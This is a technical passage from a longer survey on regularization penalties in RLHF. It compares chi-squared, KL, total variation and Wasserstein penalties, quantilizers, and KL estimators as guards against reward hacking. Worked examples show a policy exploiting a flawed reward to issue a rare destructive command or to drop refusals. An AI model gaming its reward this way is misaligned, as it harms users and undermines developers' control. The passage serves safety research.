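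The bound follows from the inequality for averages. On the standardized scale, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving from the reference to the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − ρ²) times this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by ρ gives the bound.

Change A shows how well this penalty suits rare acts. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except on the destructive command, which it overrates by 100 standard deviations. The command's true reward is average. The reference issues it so rarely that the correlation is still 0.995. Change A raises the proxy by about 0.1 standard deviations, all of it undeserved. Chi-squared for change A is about 1, so the theorem subtracts √(1 − 0.995²) × 1, or about 0.1, which cancels the false gain. Reverse KL for change A is 0.0059,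 so a penalty based on it would need a β of about 17 to cancel the gain.

The theorem suggests training the policy to maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − ρ²). The penalty is weaker when the two rewards match more closely. The developer has to guess ρ, because measuring it requires samples of the true reward. The theorem also does not guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists. The policy must avoid everything the reference never does, because otherwise chi-squared is infinite.

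### How much chi-squared helps in RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues expected chi-squared to be better than KL at keeping a language model from drifting into nonsense, because chi-squared grows exponentially with the log ratio and KL grows only linearly. They trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one as the true reward. The table gives the median and standard deviation over five runs at the best coefficient.

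| Penalty | True reward |
|---|---|
| None | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Reference, no further training | 16.37 |
| KL | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Chi-squared is ahead of KL by 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Using either penalty matters far more than the choice between them, since training without a penalty lost more than 7 points. The better argument for chi-squared is that its scores varied less between runs and it worked over a wider range of coefficients.

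Results in the other simulations are mixed. For the tomato-watering robot, a chi-squared occupancy penalty scored 9.17, compared with 6.86 for KL and 8.54 for a policy trained on the true reward. When the penalty compared only actions, chi-squared did slightly worse than KL in the glucose and pandemic simulations.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak to stop a model from exploiting gaps in its preference data. Their remedy changes one line of DPO. Write z for the probability ratio P(y)/Q(y). DPO assumes that a reply's reward is β ln z plus a constant, and their method, χPO, assumes that it is

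r(y) = β ( z + ln z ) + constant.

This relation describes the best policy when the penalty is reverse KL plus half of chi-squared. The KL part keeps every reply's probability above zero, as the formula requires.

When the policy strongly favours a reply, z is much larger than ln z, so extra reward adds to the ratio instead of multiplying it. If rewards range from 0 to R, the ratio stays below roughly 1 + R/β under the χPO penalty and below e^(R/β) under reverse KL. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,000. In the earlier example, where a flawed reward model scores the destructive command at 2, the best policy at β = 0.1 issues the command in about 0.001% of replies under the χPO penalty and 4.2% under reverse KL.

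Huang and colleagues also prove that the method's shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n). Here n is the number of labelled pairs, and C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. If the comparison policy always gives an answer that the reference gives once in 100 tries, C is 100. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C of any policy the model could represent, so the data would have to cover every bad policy as well as the good one.

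The guarantee requires people's preferences to follow the usual model, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can match the guarantee for preferences in general. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

Chi-squared can also be awkward to use. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that adding a chi-squared term would tighten the bounds for their methods, but report that it can make training numerically unstable. The length of replies is a likely cause. If a policy makes each of 500 tokens 5% more likely, the log ratio is 24, but the ratio itself is about 40 billion. Huang and colleagues clip such values to keep the numbers manageable, but the model then no longer learns from the affected pairs.

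### When no coefficient works

A penalty can only help if some coefficient makes good behaviour score higher than both cheating and keeping the old behaviour. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested this in four small grid worlds in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). In each world they trained three agents: a "frozen" one that learned in a safe version of the world and then stopped learning, a "hacking" one that learned from the flawed reward, and an "oracle" that learned from the true reward. They scored each agent by its flawed reward minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the frozen agent, then looked for any λ that gave the oracle the highest score.

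The table shows in how many of ten runs one existed. The researchers made the agents' choices random by having the agents either favour actions with higher estimated values (softmax) or take a random action 5% of the time.

| World | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | 5% random, √χ² | 5% random, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
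| Tomato watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The failures occur because no λ lets the oracle outscore both the frozen agent and the hacking agent. When the hacking agent earns more of the flawed reward than the oracle, a suitable λ exists only if the oracle gains more reward per unit of divergence. Suppose the oracle gains 5 at a divergence of 2 and the hacking agent gains 20 at a divergence of 4. The oracle beats the frozen agent only if λ is below 2.5, and beats the hacking agent only if λ is above 7.5, so no λ works. In the rocks and diamonds world, flipping a switch makes each rock worth 10 points when a diamond is worth 1, so the hacking agent outscores the oracle at any λ low enough for the oracle to beat the frozen agent.

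The test was lenient because it allowed a different λ for each run, but strict because it compared three finished agents instead of training a new one with the penalty. Such training might produce an agent that is safer than the hacking agent and better than the frozen one, as it did with Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato-watering robot. The results are evidence that penalties often can't lead an agent all the way to the best behaviour, whichever divergence the developer uses.

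Opryshko and colleagues propose screening each new experience instead. Their agent predicts how it would behave after learning from the experience, and discards the experience if that behaviour would earn less reward by the agent's current estimate. This method came close to the oracle in all four worlds, but it needs some initial data without any cheating.

### Hard caps on the probability ratio

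A developer can also forbid the policy from being more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy to take any given act. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, for tasks where the stated goal leaves out things people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

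A quantilizer ranks the reference's possible actions by reward and picks at random from the top fraction h, in proportion to the reference's probabilities. With h = 0.1 it samples from the best tenth. Every action's probability is then at most 1/h times what it was, so for any hidden cost c that is never negative,

(average of c under the quantilizer) ≤ (1/h) × (average of c under the reference).

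If the reference causes an average of 0.01 hidden damage per action, a quantilizer with h = 0.1 causes an average of at most 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. A limit on KL divergence gives no comparable bound. If each destructive command costs a million dollars, the reference loses an average of one dollar per reply, and change A raises that to 1,000 dollars with a KL divergence of only 0.0059 nats.

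Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result that this guarantee is the best possible when only the reference's average cost is known. An adversary who chose the costs could put them all on the action whose probability the policy had scaled up most, so the worst case depends on the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. For a given largest ratio, the quantilizer earns the most reward. But Carey also shows that the guarantee requires the stated reward to err only by overrating actions. If it can also underrate them by any amount, only imitating the reference has a guarantee.

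In Carey's experiments, agents that maximized a flawed reward cheated in all three simulated tasks, and quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with h = 0.01 was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers there learned from limited human demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal one.

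The effect of a cap also depends on the unit of comparison. A limit of 10 on each token's ratio allows a ratio of 100,000 after five tokens, so the cap has to apply to whole replies or whole runs. Even then, it does not stop a model from losing behaviour that the reference has. A quantilizer with h = 0.1 drops nine tenths of what the reference does, including any refusals that the reward scores too low.

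### Why a total variation limit is worse

Total variation, at the other extreme, penalizes moving probability to any act equally, however rare the act is. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability of only those actions with the highest expected reward, since raising any other would use up part of the limit for less reward. This is dangerous when the action with the highest expected reward is harmful. With a limit of 0.01, a policy could issue the destructive command in 1% of replies even if the reference were a perfect copy of people who never issue it.

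Reverse KL would be infinite in that case, which is why Cohen and colleagues prefer it. The advantage is smaller if the reference gives every possible reply a nonzero probability. Issuing the command 1% of the time gives a reverse KL of 0.08 nats if the reference issues it once in a million replies, and 0.22 nats if it issues it once in a trillion.

### What each choice costs in forgone improvement

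A divergence doesn't distinguish a rare harmful act from a rare good one. Suppose the reference gives the correct solution to one prompt once in 1,000 tries, and a harmful reply to another once in a million. A flawed reward model assigns a reward of 1 to both responses and 0 to all others. The table shows how often the best policy under each limit produces each response.

| Limit | Correct solution | Harmful reply |
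|---|---|---|
| Total variation penalty, any β below 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.0006% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.0005 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, h = 0.001 | 100% | 0.1% |

At the same β, chi-squared prevents almost all of the improvement that KL allows. If a developer weakens the chi-squared penalty two-hundredfold, the policy gives the correct solution every time, and the harmful reply is still about 20 times rarer than under KL. But the harmful reply is also a thousand times more common than before, the same increase as in change A. The quantilizer has the same tradeoff here, because both it and the weakened chi-squared penalty let the policy multiply a rare act's probability by about 1,000.

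Cohen and colleagues accept a similar drawback for KL, expecting that any penalty strong enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could also hold back a system capable of better-than-human work. A better reference reduces this drawback. If further supervised training raised the reference's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten without making harmful replies more common, a quantilizer with h = 0.1 would find the solution every time, and the harmful reply would be at most ten times as likely as under the reference.

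## Treating similar outputs as close: Wasserstein penalties

An f-divergence used as a training penalty can penalize a policy as much for using a synonym as for changing the subject. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about a picture of a small cat. The reference usually answers "cat", one policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". JS puts both policies at the same distance from the reference, although "kitten" is a reasonable answer and "table" is wrong. The Wasserstein distance puts the "kitten" policy closer if the distance assigned between the words "cat" and "kitten" is small.

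Wasserstein Policy Regularization replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein distance between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, computed at each position in a reply.

### From embeddings to a penalty on each token

The cost C_ij between tokens i and j is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings in the reference model, and it stays fixed throughout training. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

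Finding the cheapest plan for moving probability is slow when the vocabulary is large, so the researchers solve a smoothed version of the problem:

min over plans γ of Σ γ_ij C_ij − (1/λ) H(γ).

Here H is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the plan spreads probability over many pairs of tokens. As λ grows, the result approaches the ordinary Wasserstein distance. The main experiments used λ = 100.

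The best smoothed plan has the form γ_ij = u_i K_ij v_j, where K_ij = exp(−λ C_ij). The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the numbers u and v in a few steps:

1. Set every u and v to 1.
2. Set u_i = P_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j, so that the plan's row totals match the policy's probabilities.
3. Set v_j = Q_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i, so that its column totals match the reference's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle or the number of rounds reaches a limit, which was 10 for summaries and 50 for dialogue.

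Each token's penalty comes from its dual variable, φ_i = (1/λ) ln u_i. (The paper's formula has a minus sign, but its proof implies a plus.) Up to a constant shared by all tokens, φ_i is the rate at which the smoothed distance rises as the policy gives token i more probability. Training subtracts βφ_i from the reward whenever the policy writes token i, just as the usual penalty subtracts β times the log ratio.

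Suppose the reference gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "kitten" and "table" 0.1 each, and the policy moves 0.3 from "cat" to "kitten". If the transport cost between those two words is 0.2, then, without smoothing, φ is 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat". If the 0.3 went to "table" instead, at a cost of 1, φ would be 1 higher for "table" than for "cat". With reverse KL, the log ratio of the word that gains probability is 1.86 higher than that of "cat" in both cases.

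Two truncations make the calculation practical. For each token, the researchers keep only the distances to its 512 nearest neighbours and set K to zero for all other tokens, which treats them as infinitely far away. At each position, they also keep only the 128 most likely tokens of each distribution and the token the policy wrote, and pool the remaining probability in a dummy token. With both truncations, 1,000 training steps took 4.593 hours, compared with 4.481 for KL, an increase of 2.5%. Peak memory on one GPU rose more, from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

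### Seven penalties compared

Na and colleagues compared their penalty with six others by training Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a dialogue. The dialogue task used a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. For each task, all runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model. The researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the best.

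For each of 50 randomly drawn prompts, GPT-4o then chose the better of two models' responses, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table shows how often each model won against the starting model and against the model trained with reverse KL. The α-divergence at α = 0.5 is an f-divergence that lies between forward and reverse KL.

| Penalty | Summaries: β | vs. start | vs. reverse KL | Dialogue: β | vs. start | vs. reverse KL |
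|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.005 | 0.848 | – | 0.001 | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.05 | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.0001 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| JS | 0.05 | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.01 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| α-divergence | 0.01 | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.05 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.01 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| Chi-squared | 0.001 | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.001 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.0005 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

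Only the Wasserstein penalty beat reverse KL on both dialogue and summaries. Forward KL won 56.4% of its dialogue comparisons with reverse KL but only 4.0% of its summary comparisons, while chi-squared did well on summaries and badly on dialogue. A developer who tested only one task could easily misjudge forward KL or chi-squared.

The forward KL result on dialogue also used a β of 0.0001, which is close to no penalty. The comparison includes no run without a penalty, so it can't rule out that forward KL won there because its penalty was so weak. On summaries, Na and colleagues attribute the failures of forward KL and total variation to probability ratios that can explode and destabilize training. If they are right, those results depend on how training computes the penalty from sampled tokens as well as on the choice of divergence.

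With 250 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.03. The Wasserstein penalty's results against reverse KL are therefore unlikely to be due to a chance selection of prompts, but repeating the evaluation does not show how much the results would change with retraining. The win rate was also lower for other models, at 0.560 for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on dialogue and 0.532 for Gemma-7B on summaries, which is within the margin of error.

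On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades single answers instead of comparing pairs, the Wasserstein model scored 4.272, the α-divergence model 4.256 and the reverse KL model 4.000. JS, total variation and chi-squared also scored above reverse KL, although all three had lost to it in the pairwise dialogue comparisons, so GPT-4's ranking of the penalties depended on how it was used as a judge. In a programming test that needed no judge, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79% of 5,000 problems with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32% with reverse KL, a difference of about 24 problems.

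None of these outcomes measures safety. Even for the dialogue task, whose training data cover harmlessness, the judge compared responses only on helpfulness. The results show that small models trained with this penalty can produce responses that GPT-4o judges favorably, but not that the penalty prevents reward hacking or preserves refusals.

### Does similarity explain the gain?

During training on summaries, the Wasserstein penalty had a correlation of 0.917 with the KL penalty. It was also more lenient, rising by only 0.579 for each unit of KL when both were put on a common scale. It correlated much more weakly with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, at 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on dialogue. The KL penalty's correlations with BERTScore were 0.17 and 0.02.

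The published settings suggest one reason why the penalties might be so alike. If none of a token's 512 neighbours is among the tokens kept at a position, K connects it to no other ordinary token. Ignoring the dummy token, ten Sinkhorn rounds then give it

φ_i = (1/λ) [ ln P_i + 9 ln( P_i/Q_i ) ],

which is mostly a rescaled reverse KL penalty. Much the same happens if the token has neighbours at a large distance. The likeliest next tokens were about 3.6 apart on average, and at λ = 100 that makes K equal to e^−360, too small to matter after ten rounds. The number of rounds would then act as a hidden penalty coefficient. This might explain why the win rate against reverse KL on summaries was 0.328 with 5 rounds, 0.608 with 10 and 0.536 with 30.

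This is an inference from the settings, and the code may rescale the distances. Na and colleagues report that the algorithm converged when run on dialogue, and they show an example in which a near-synonym received a small penalty. Still, a developer adopting the method should check that swapping two synonyms is penalized less than swapping two unrelated words.

Embedding distances may also be less informative than expected. Similarity between embeddings usually means their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In eight models, *LLaCO* (2026) found that at least 94.8% of token pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. The average cosine between a token and its closest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. A cost based on cosines is therefore lower for a token's few close neighbours but nearly the same for almost every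 other pair, which brings the distance close to a multiple of total variation.

A control experiment on a related task tests whether the discounts need to reflect meaning. *WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein-type loss for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The paper scores GPT-2 models by how much their answers overlap with reference answers. The score was 22.08 with equal costs for all pairs, 23.47 with embedding costs shuffled at random among tokens, and 23.94 with the real embedding costs. Most of the improvement over equal costs therefore appeared even when the costs were unrelated to meaning. The real costs added about 0.5 points, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.26 over three training runs.

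The same study points out that the smoothed distance is generally not smallest when the two distributions are equal. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and λ times the cost between them is 2. The smoothed distance is then smallest when the policy gives them about 0.80 and 0.20, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference even without a reward. Subtracting half of each distribution's smoothed distance to itself removes this bias and gives the Sinkhorn divergence.

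### Changed digits and missing negations

The distance assigned between outputs affects which mistakes a model makes. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015) showed this with a model that recognized handwritten digits, where the distance between two digits was their numerical difference raised to a power p. When p was near zero, all wrong digits were about equally far from the right one, and the model put nearly all its probability on the right digit. As p rose, it spread more probability over neighbouring digits.

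A Wasserstein penalty based on embeddings can be small for dangerous changes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) lists the nearest neighbours of the token "450", starting with 550, 850 and 460. A penalty based on such embeddings would be smaller for changing 450 to 850 than for changing it to 460.

In this example, an assistant is giving the dose of a medicine in milligrams. After the word "Take", the reference writes "450" with probability 0.998 and "about" or "850" with probability 0.001 each. One policy moves 0.30 of probability from "450" to "about", as in "about 450", and another moves 0.30 from "450" to "850". The embedding cost is one minus the cosine. We assume a cosine of 0.02 between "450" and "about", typical of an unrelated pair in the *LLaCO* measurements, and 0.49 between "450" and "850", typical of a close neighbour. The last column instead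 uses the relative change in the dose as the cost.

| Change | Reverse KL | Wasserstein, embedding cost | Wasserstein, dose cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "450" to "about" | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0 |
| "450" to "850" | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Reverse KL treats the changes as equal. The embedding cost makes the near-doubling of the dose half as expensive as the harmless hedge.

Opposites cause a similar problem, because words such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) examined 11 small and mostly older models and found cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 for pairs of opposites in the same cluster of embeddings. The average for all pairs of tokens was 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.42 in BERT. A better measure of distance may be possible, because *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers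 applied to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 recognize opposites almost perfectly, even though cosine similarity separates opposites from synonyms poorly.

A token-level cost, by contrast, probably penalizes an added "not" heavily. To write "do not transfer the money" instead of "do transfer the money", a policy has to move probability from "transfer" to "not" at one position, and those two tokens are likely to be far apart. But the cost depends only on the tokens being compared, not on the words that follow. If the reference begins a reply with "Your refund will arrive" and the policy begins with "We have cancelled your refund", the first comparison is between "Your" and "We", regardless of what each reply goes on to say about the refund.

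### Comparing whole responses

A cost between whole responses could take the rest of the sentence into account. The usual way to compute one is to give each response a single embedding, but these embeddings often miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the sentence-embedding model SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants left a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence left 0.98. If the cost is one minus the cosine, moving 0.30 of a policy's probability from the original to the reworded sentence gives a distance of 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.012, and moving it to the negated sentence gives 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006. The negation gets half the penalty of the rewording, although a token cost would probably catch this kind of change. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025)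 fine-tunes embedding models on contrasting sentences to make them more sensitive to negation, and an overseer could test such a model on pairs of opposite instructions before using it.

Other researchers compare models' hidden states, their internal activations as they read or write text. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to distinguish the policy's final-layer states across a whole response from the reference model's, and penalized the policy when the network succeeded. Adding this penalty to DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 27.8% to 29.7% for Gemma2-2B and from 32.3% to 33.9% for Llama-3-8B. Because the policy and the reference model read the same responses from a fixed dataset, the penalty measures changes in how the policy represents those texts, not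 in what it would write.

Two papers from 2026 also apply transport costs to units larger than tokens, but for other purposes. *OTROPE* uses distances between embedded prompt–response pairs to estimate one policy's performance from data produced by another. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* compares spans of hidden states to find where lines of reasoning separate. Neither provides evidence that a cost between whole responses makes a safe training penalty.

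### Costs based on consequences

An overseer cares most about an output's consequences, so the most direct approach is to base the cost on them. The dose column in the table is a simple case. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) describes a similar loss for predicting numbers, in which the cost is the numerical difference between the predicted and correct tokens. *HouseholdBench* (2026) found that adding this loss to ordinary fine-tuning improved numerical predictions with about 1% more computation. The loss applies only to number tokens, and it needs more care when a model writes one digit at a time, because changing a "4" to an "8" changes a dose by 4 if it is the last digit but by 400 if it is the first digit of 450.

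The choice of cost matters even more because a Wasserstein penalty largely ignores how rare an act is. Without smoothing, the best policy takes each output z of the reference and moves all its probability to whichever output y has the highest value of

r(y) − β c(y, z).

The reference probability of y does not appear. In the earlier example, a flawed reward model scores the rare destructive command at 2 and the better ordinary behaviour at 1. With β = 0.1 and a cost of 1, the best policy always issues the command, whereas under reverse KL it does so 4.2% of the time. A cost above 10 would keep the command's probability at one in a million, but only an overseer who anticipated the command would set the cost that high.

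*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses examples instead of a list to identify harm. It gives more weight to fine-tuning examples that bring the dataset closer to a few dozen verified safe ones and further from a set of harmful ones, measuring both with transport distances. The method reweights the training data and does not penalize the policy's own behaviour, but the same distances could in principle supply a cost for a penalty.

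Learned measures of harm also make mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes an earlier harm model trained on pairs of responses, which had to rate one response as more harmful even when both were fine. That model gave two safe responses scores of 0.80 and 0.70 and classed both as unsafe. A transport cost built on such scores would discourage safe replies that contain alarming words. It could also miss a harmful act unlike any in the harm model's training data. Adding a reverse KL penalty would give some protection against acts that nobody anticipated, but it would also penalize harmless rewordings again.

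## Estimating the penalty from samples

The worked examples had only a few possible outputs, so adding up KL term by term was easy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are 10^2500 possible responses of exactly 500 tokens. Without a length limit, the sum runs over infinitely many texts, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025). Developers therefore sample responses from the policy and average a quantity calculated from the two models' probabilities. Their choice of quantity affects the KL estimate in the training log and can also change what the penalty does.

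### Three estimators

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, discuss three popular formulas, which the researcher John Schulman set out in a blog post. For a token or response y sampled from the policy, they are

k1 = ln( P(y)/Q(y) ),

k2 = ½ ( ln( P(y)/Q(y) ) )²,

k3 = Q(y)/P(y) − 1 + ln( P(y)/Q(y) ).

The average of k1 under the policy is reverse KL by definition, although a single sample can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is close to KL only when the two distributions are close. k3 adds Q/P − 1 to k1. This extra term averages zero under the policy, because Σ P × Q/P = Σ Q = 1, so k3 has the same average as k1 but, unlike k1, is never negative.

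If the policy samples a token whose probability has risen from 0.000001 to 0.001, like the destructive command in change A, k1 is ln 1,000 = 6.9, k2 is half the square of k1, or 23.9, and k3 is 0.001 − 1 + 6.9 = 5.9. If it samples a refusal, whose probability fell from 0.099999 to 0.000001 in change B, k1 is −11.5, k2 is 66 and k3 is about 100,000.

The next table shows how the estimators perform on all three changes. The standard deviations are for a single sample.

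| Change | Reverse KL (average of k1 and k3) | Average of k2 | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare command | 0.0059 | 0.024 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| B: lost refusals | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 100 |
| C: rewording | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

In change C, k3 is about seven times less noisy than k1, which is why many developers prefer it. In change B, k3 is nearly useless. Of 10,000 batches of 100 responses, about 9,999 contain no refusal, and in those batches k3 averages about 0.008 instead of the correct 0.108. In the remaining batch it averages about 1,000, and k3 is correct on average only because this rare, very high estimate offsets all the low ones.

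Amini and colleagues found the same weakness in a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 and k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The extreme values came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the fine-tuned one had almost stopped writing. The researchers attribute k3's low average to numerical instability, but having too few negative reviews in the samples would also lower it.

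Their own estimator computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in a sampled response, instead of using only the token the policy wrote. The result is unbiased (right on average), never negative and never noisier than k1. In the film-review test, it gave 6.76 ± 0.11.

Exact sums need a lot of memory because vocabularies now often have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba therefore sum over the 32 most likely tokens and use one sampled token to represent the rest. Leaving out the sampled token barely changed accuracy in their forward KL runs (42.2% against 42.3%). An overseer should still include it, since the token that begins a rare act may well fall outside the top 32.

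### From a value to a gradient

Training needs a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. An estimator k has the average Σ P(y) k(y), and an adjustment changes both factors:

∇ Σ P k = Σ P ∇k + Σ k ∇P.

Developers can add k to the loss, which the training software differentiates and minimizes. The software treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it computes only Σ P ∇k. Developers can instead subtract k from the reward, which makes the sampled response less likely in proportion to k and yields only Σ k ∇P. The gradient of k's average is the sum of these two terms, so either term alone can differ from the gradient of KL, even if k's average equals KL.

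For k1, P ∇k1 equals ∇P, which sums to zero over all outcomes because probabilities always sum to one. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but no penalty on average. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the full reverse KL gradient. Tang and Munos show that using k2 in the loss also gives this gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of reverse KL. Using k3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL, which they call "reverse KL".

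The difference matters for rare acts. When the policy samples the destructive command, k1 in the reward pushes the command's probability down with a weight of 6.9, while k3 in the loss does so with a weight of 1 − Q/P, or 0.999. If the reference had issued the command once in a trillion replies, the weight would rise to 20.7 for k1 but could never exceed 1 for k3. A developer who puts k3 in the loss may therefore expect reverse KL's protection against new acts but get forward KL's, which is much weaker.

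Tang and Munos confirmed the switch of direction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, where training with k3 in the loss approached the forward KL optimum. In language models, the effect depended on how far the model was from its reference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics stayed close to its reference, and k3 in the loss gave similar results to the correct gradient. When they trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two started far apart, and k3 in the loss did little to reduce reverse KL.

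k3 in the reward is worse. Its average gradient is that of reverse KL minus that of forward KL, so lowering this penalty can mean losing more of the reference's behaviour. If the policy in change B happens to refuse, k3 subtracts about 100,000β from the reward and makes refusals rarer still. k1 adds 11.5β, which helps to bring them back.

A token-by-token penalty in the loss also does not account for how a token affects what follows. Suppose both models are equally likely to open a reply with "Well" but continue very differently. Subtracting the penalty from the whole response's reward discourages that opening, but the token-by-token penalty does not.

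### What the choice does in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The policy wrote five responses to each problem, and the algorithm, RLOO, compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other four.

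| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

The researchers then compared the two stable arrangements on mathematics and on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Qwen, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. For Llama, the relative gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. In a separate test with Qwen, putting k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat k3 in the loss alone.

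These results are good evidence against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward. The comparison between the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, is less clear because the same β may not restrain the policy equally in both. Accuracy fell as β rose, so k1 in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. Shah and colleagues did measure a lower forward KL with k3 in the loss, but they say that this does not directly explain the gap. They did not measure safety.

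The rest of the algorithm matters as well. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, trained three Qwen3 models using GRPO with the KL penalty in the reward, and all three collapsed. Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides the differences in reward within each group of responses by their standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one.

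To fix this, they first normalize the rewards for correctness. For each token, they then subtract β times the sum of k1 from that token to the end of the response. The 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had a 63.9% chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 16 tries, compared with 51.3% when the penalty was in the loss. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the loss penalty did better, at 46.5% against 41.1%. For the smallest model, replacing k1 with k3 in the new method raised the score from 27.0% to 32.2% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 20.3% to 11.8% on AIME 2025.

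Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite placement, a token-level penalty in the loss. They argue that in long chains of reasoning, a penalty on the whole response penalizes each token for all the divergence after it. In their search-engine task, an existing method with a whole-response penalty scored 10.6%, against 31.2% for GRPO, although the two differ in other ways. Replacing sampled k3 with their 32-token forward KL raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. Since k3 in the loss already follows forward KL at each token, most of that gain probably came from reduced noise.

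These experiments leave unclear which placement gives the highest accuracy. A developer who wants reverse KL's protection against rare new acts is safer using k1 in the reward, applied after any normalization, or k2 in the loss if a token-level penalty is enough.

### What the policy's own samples miss

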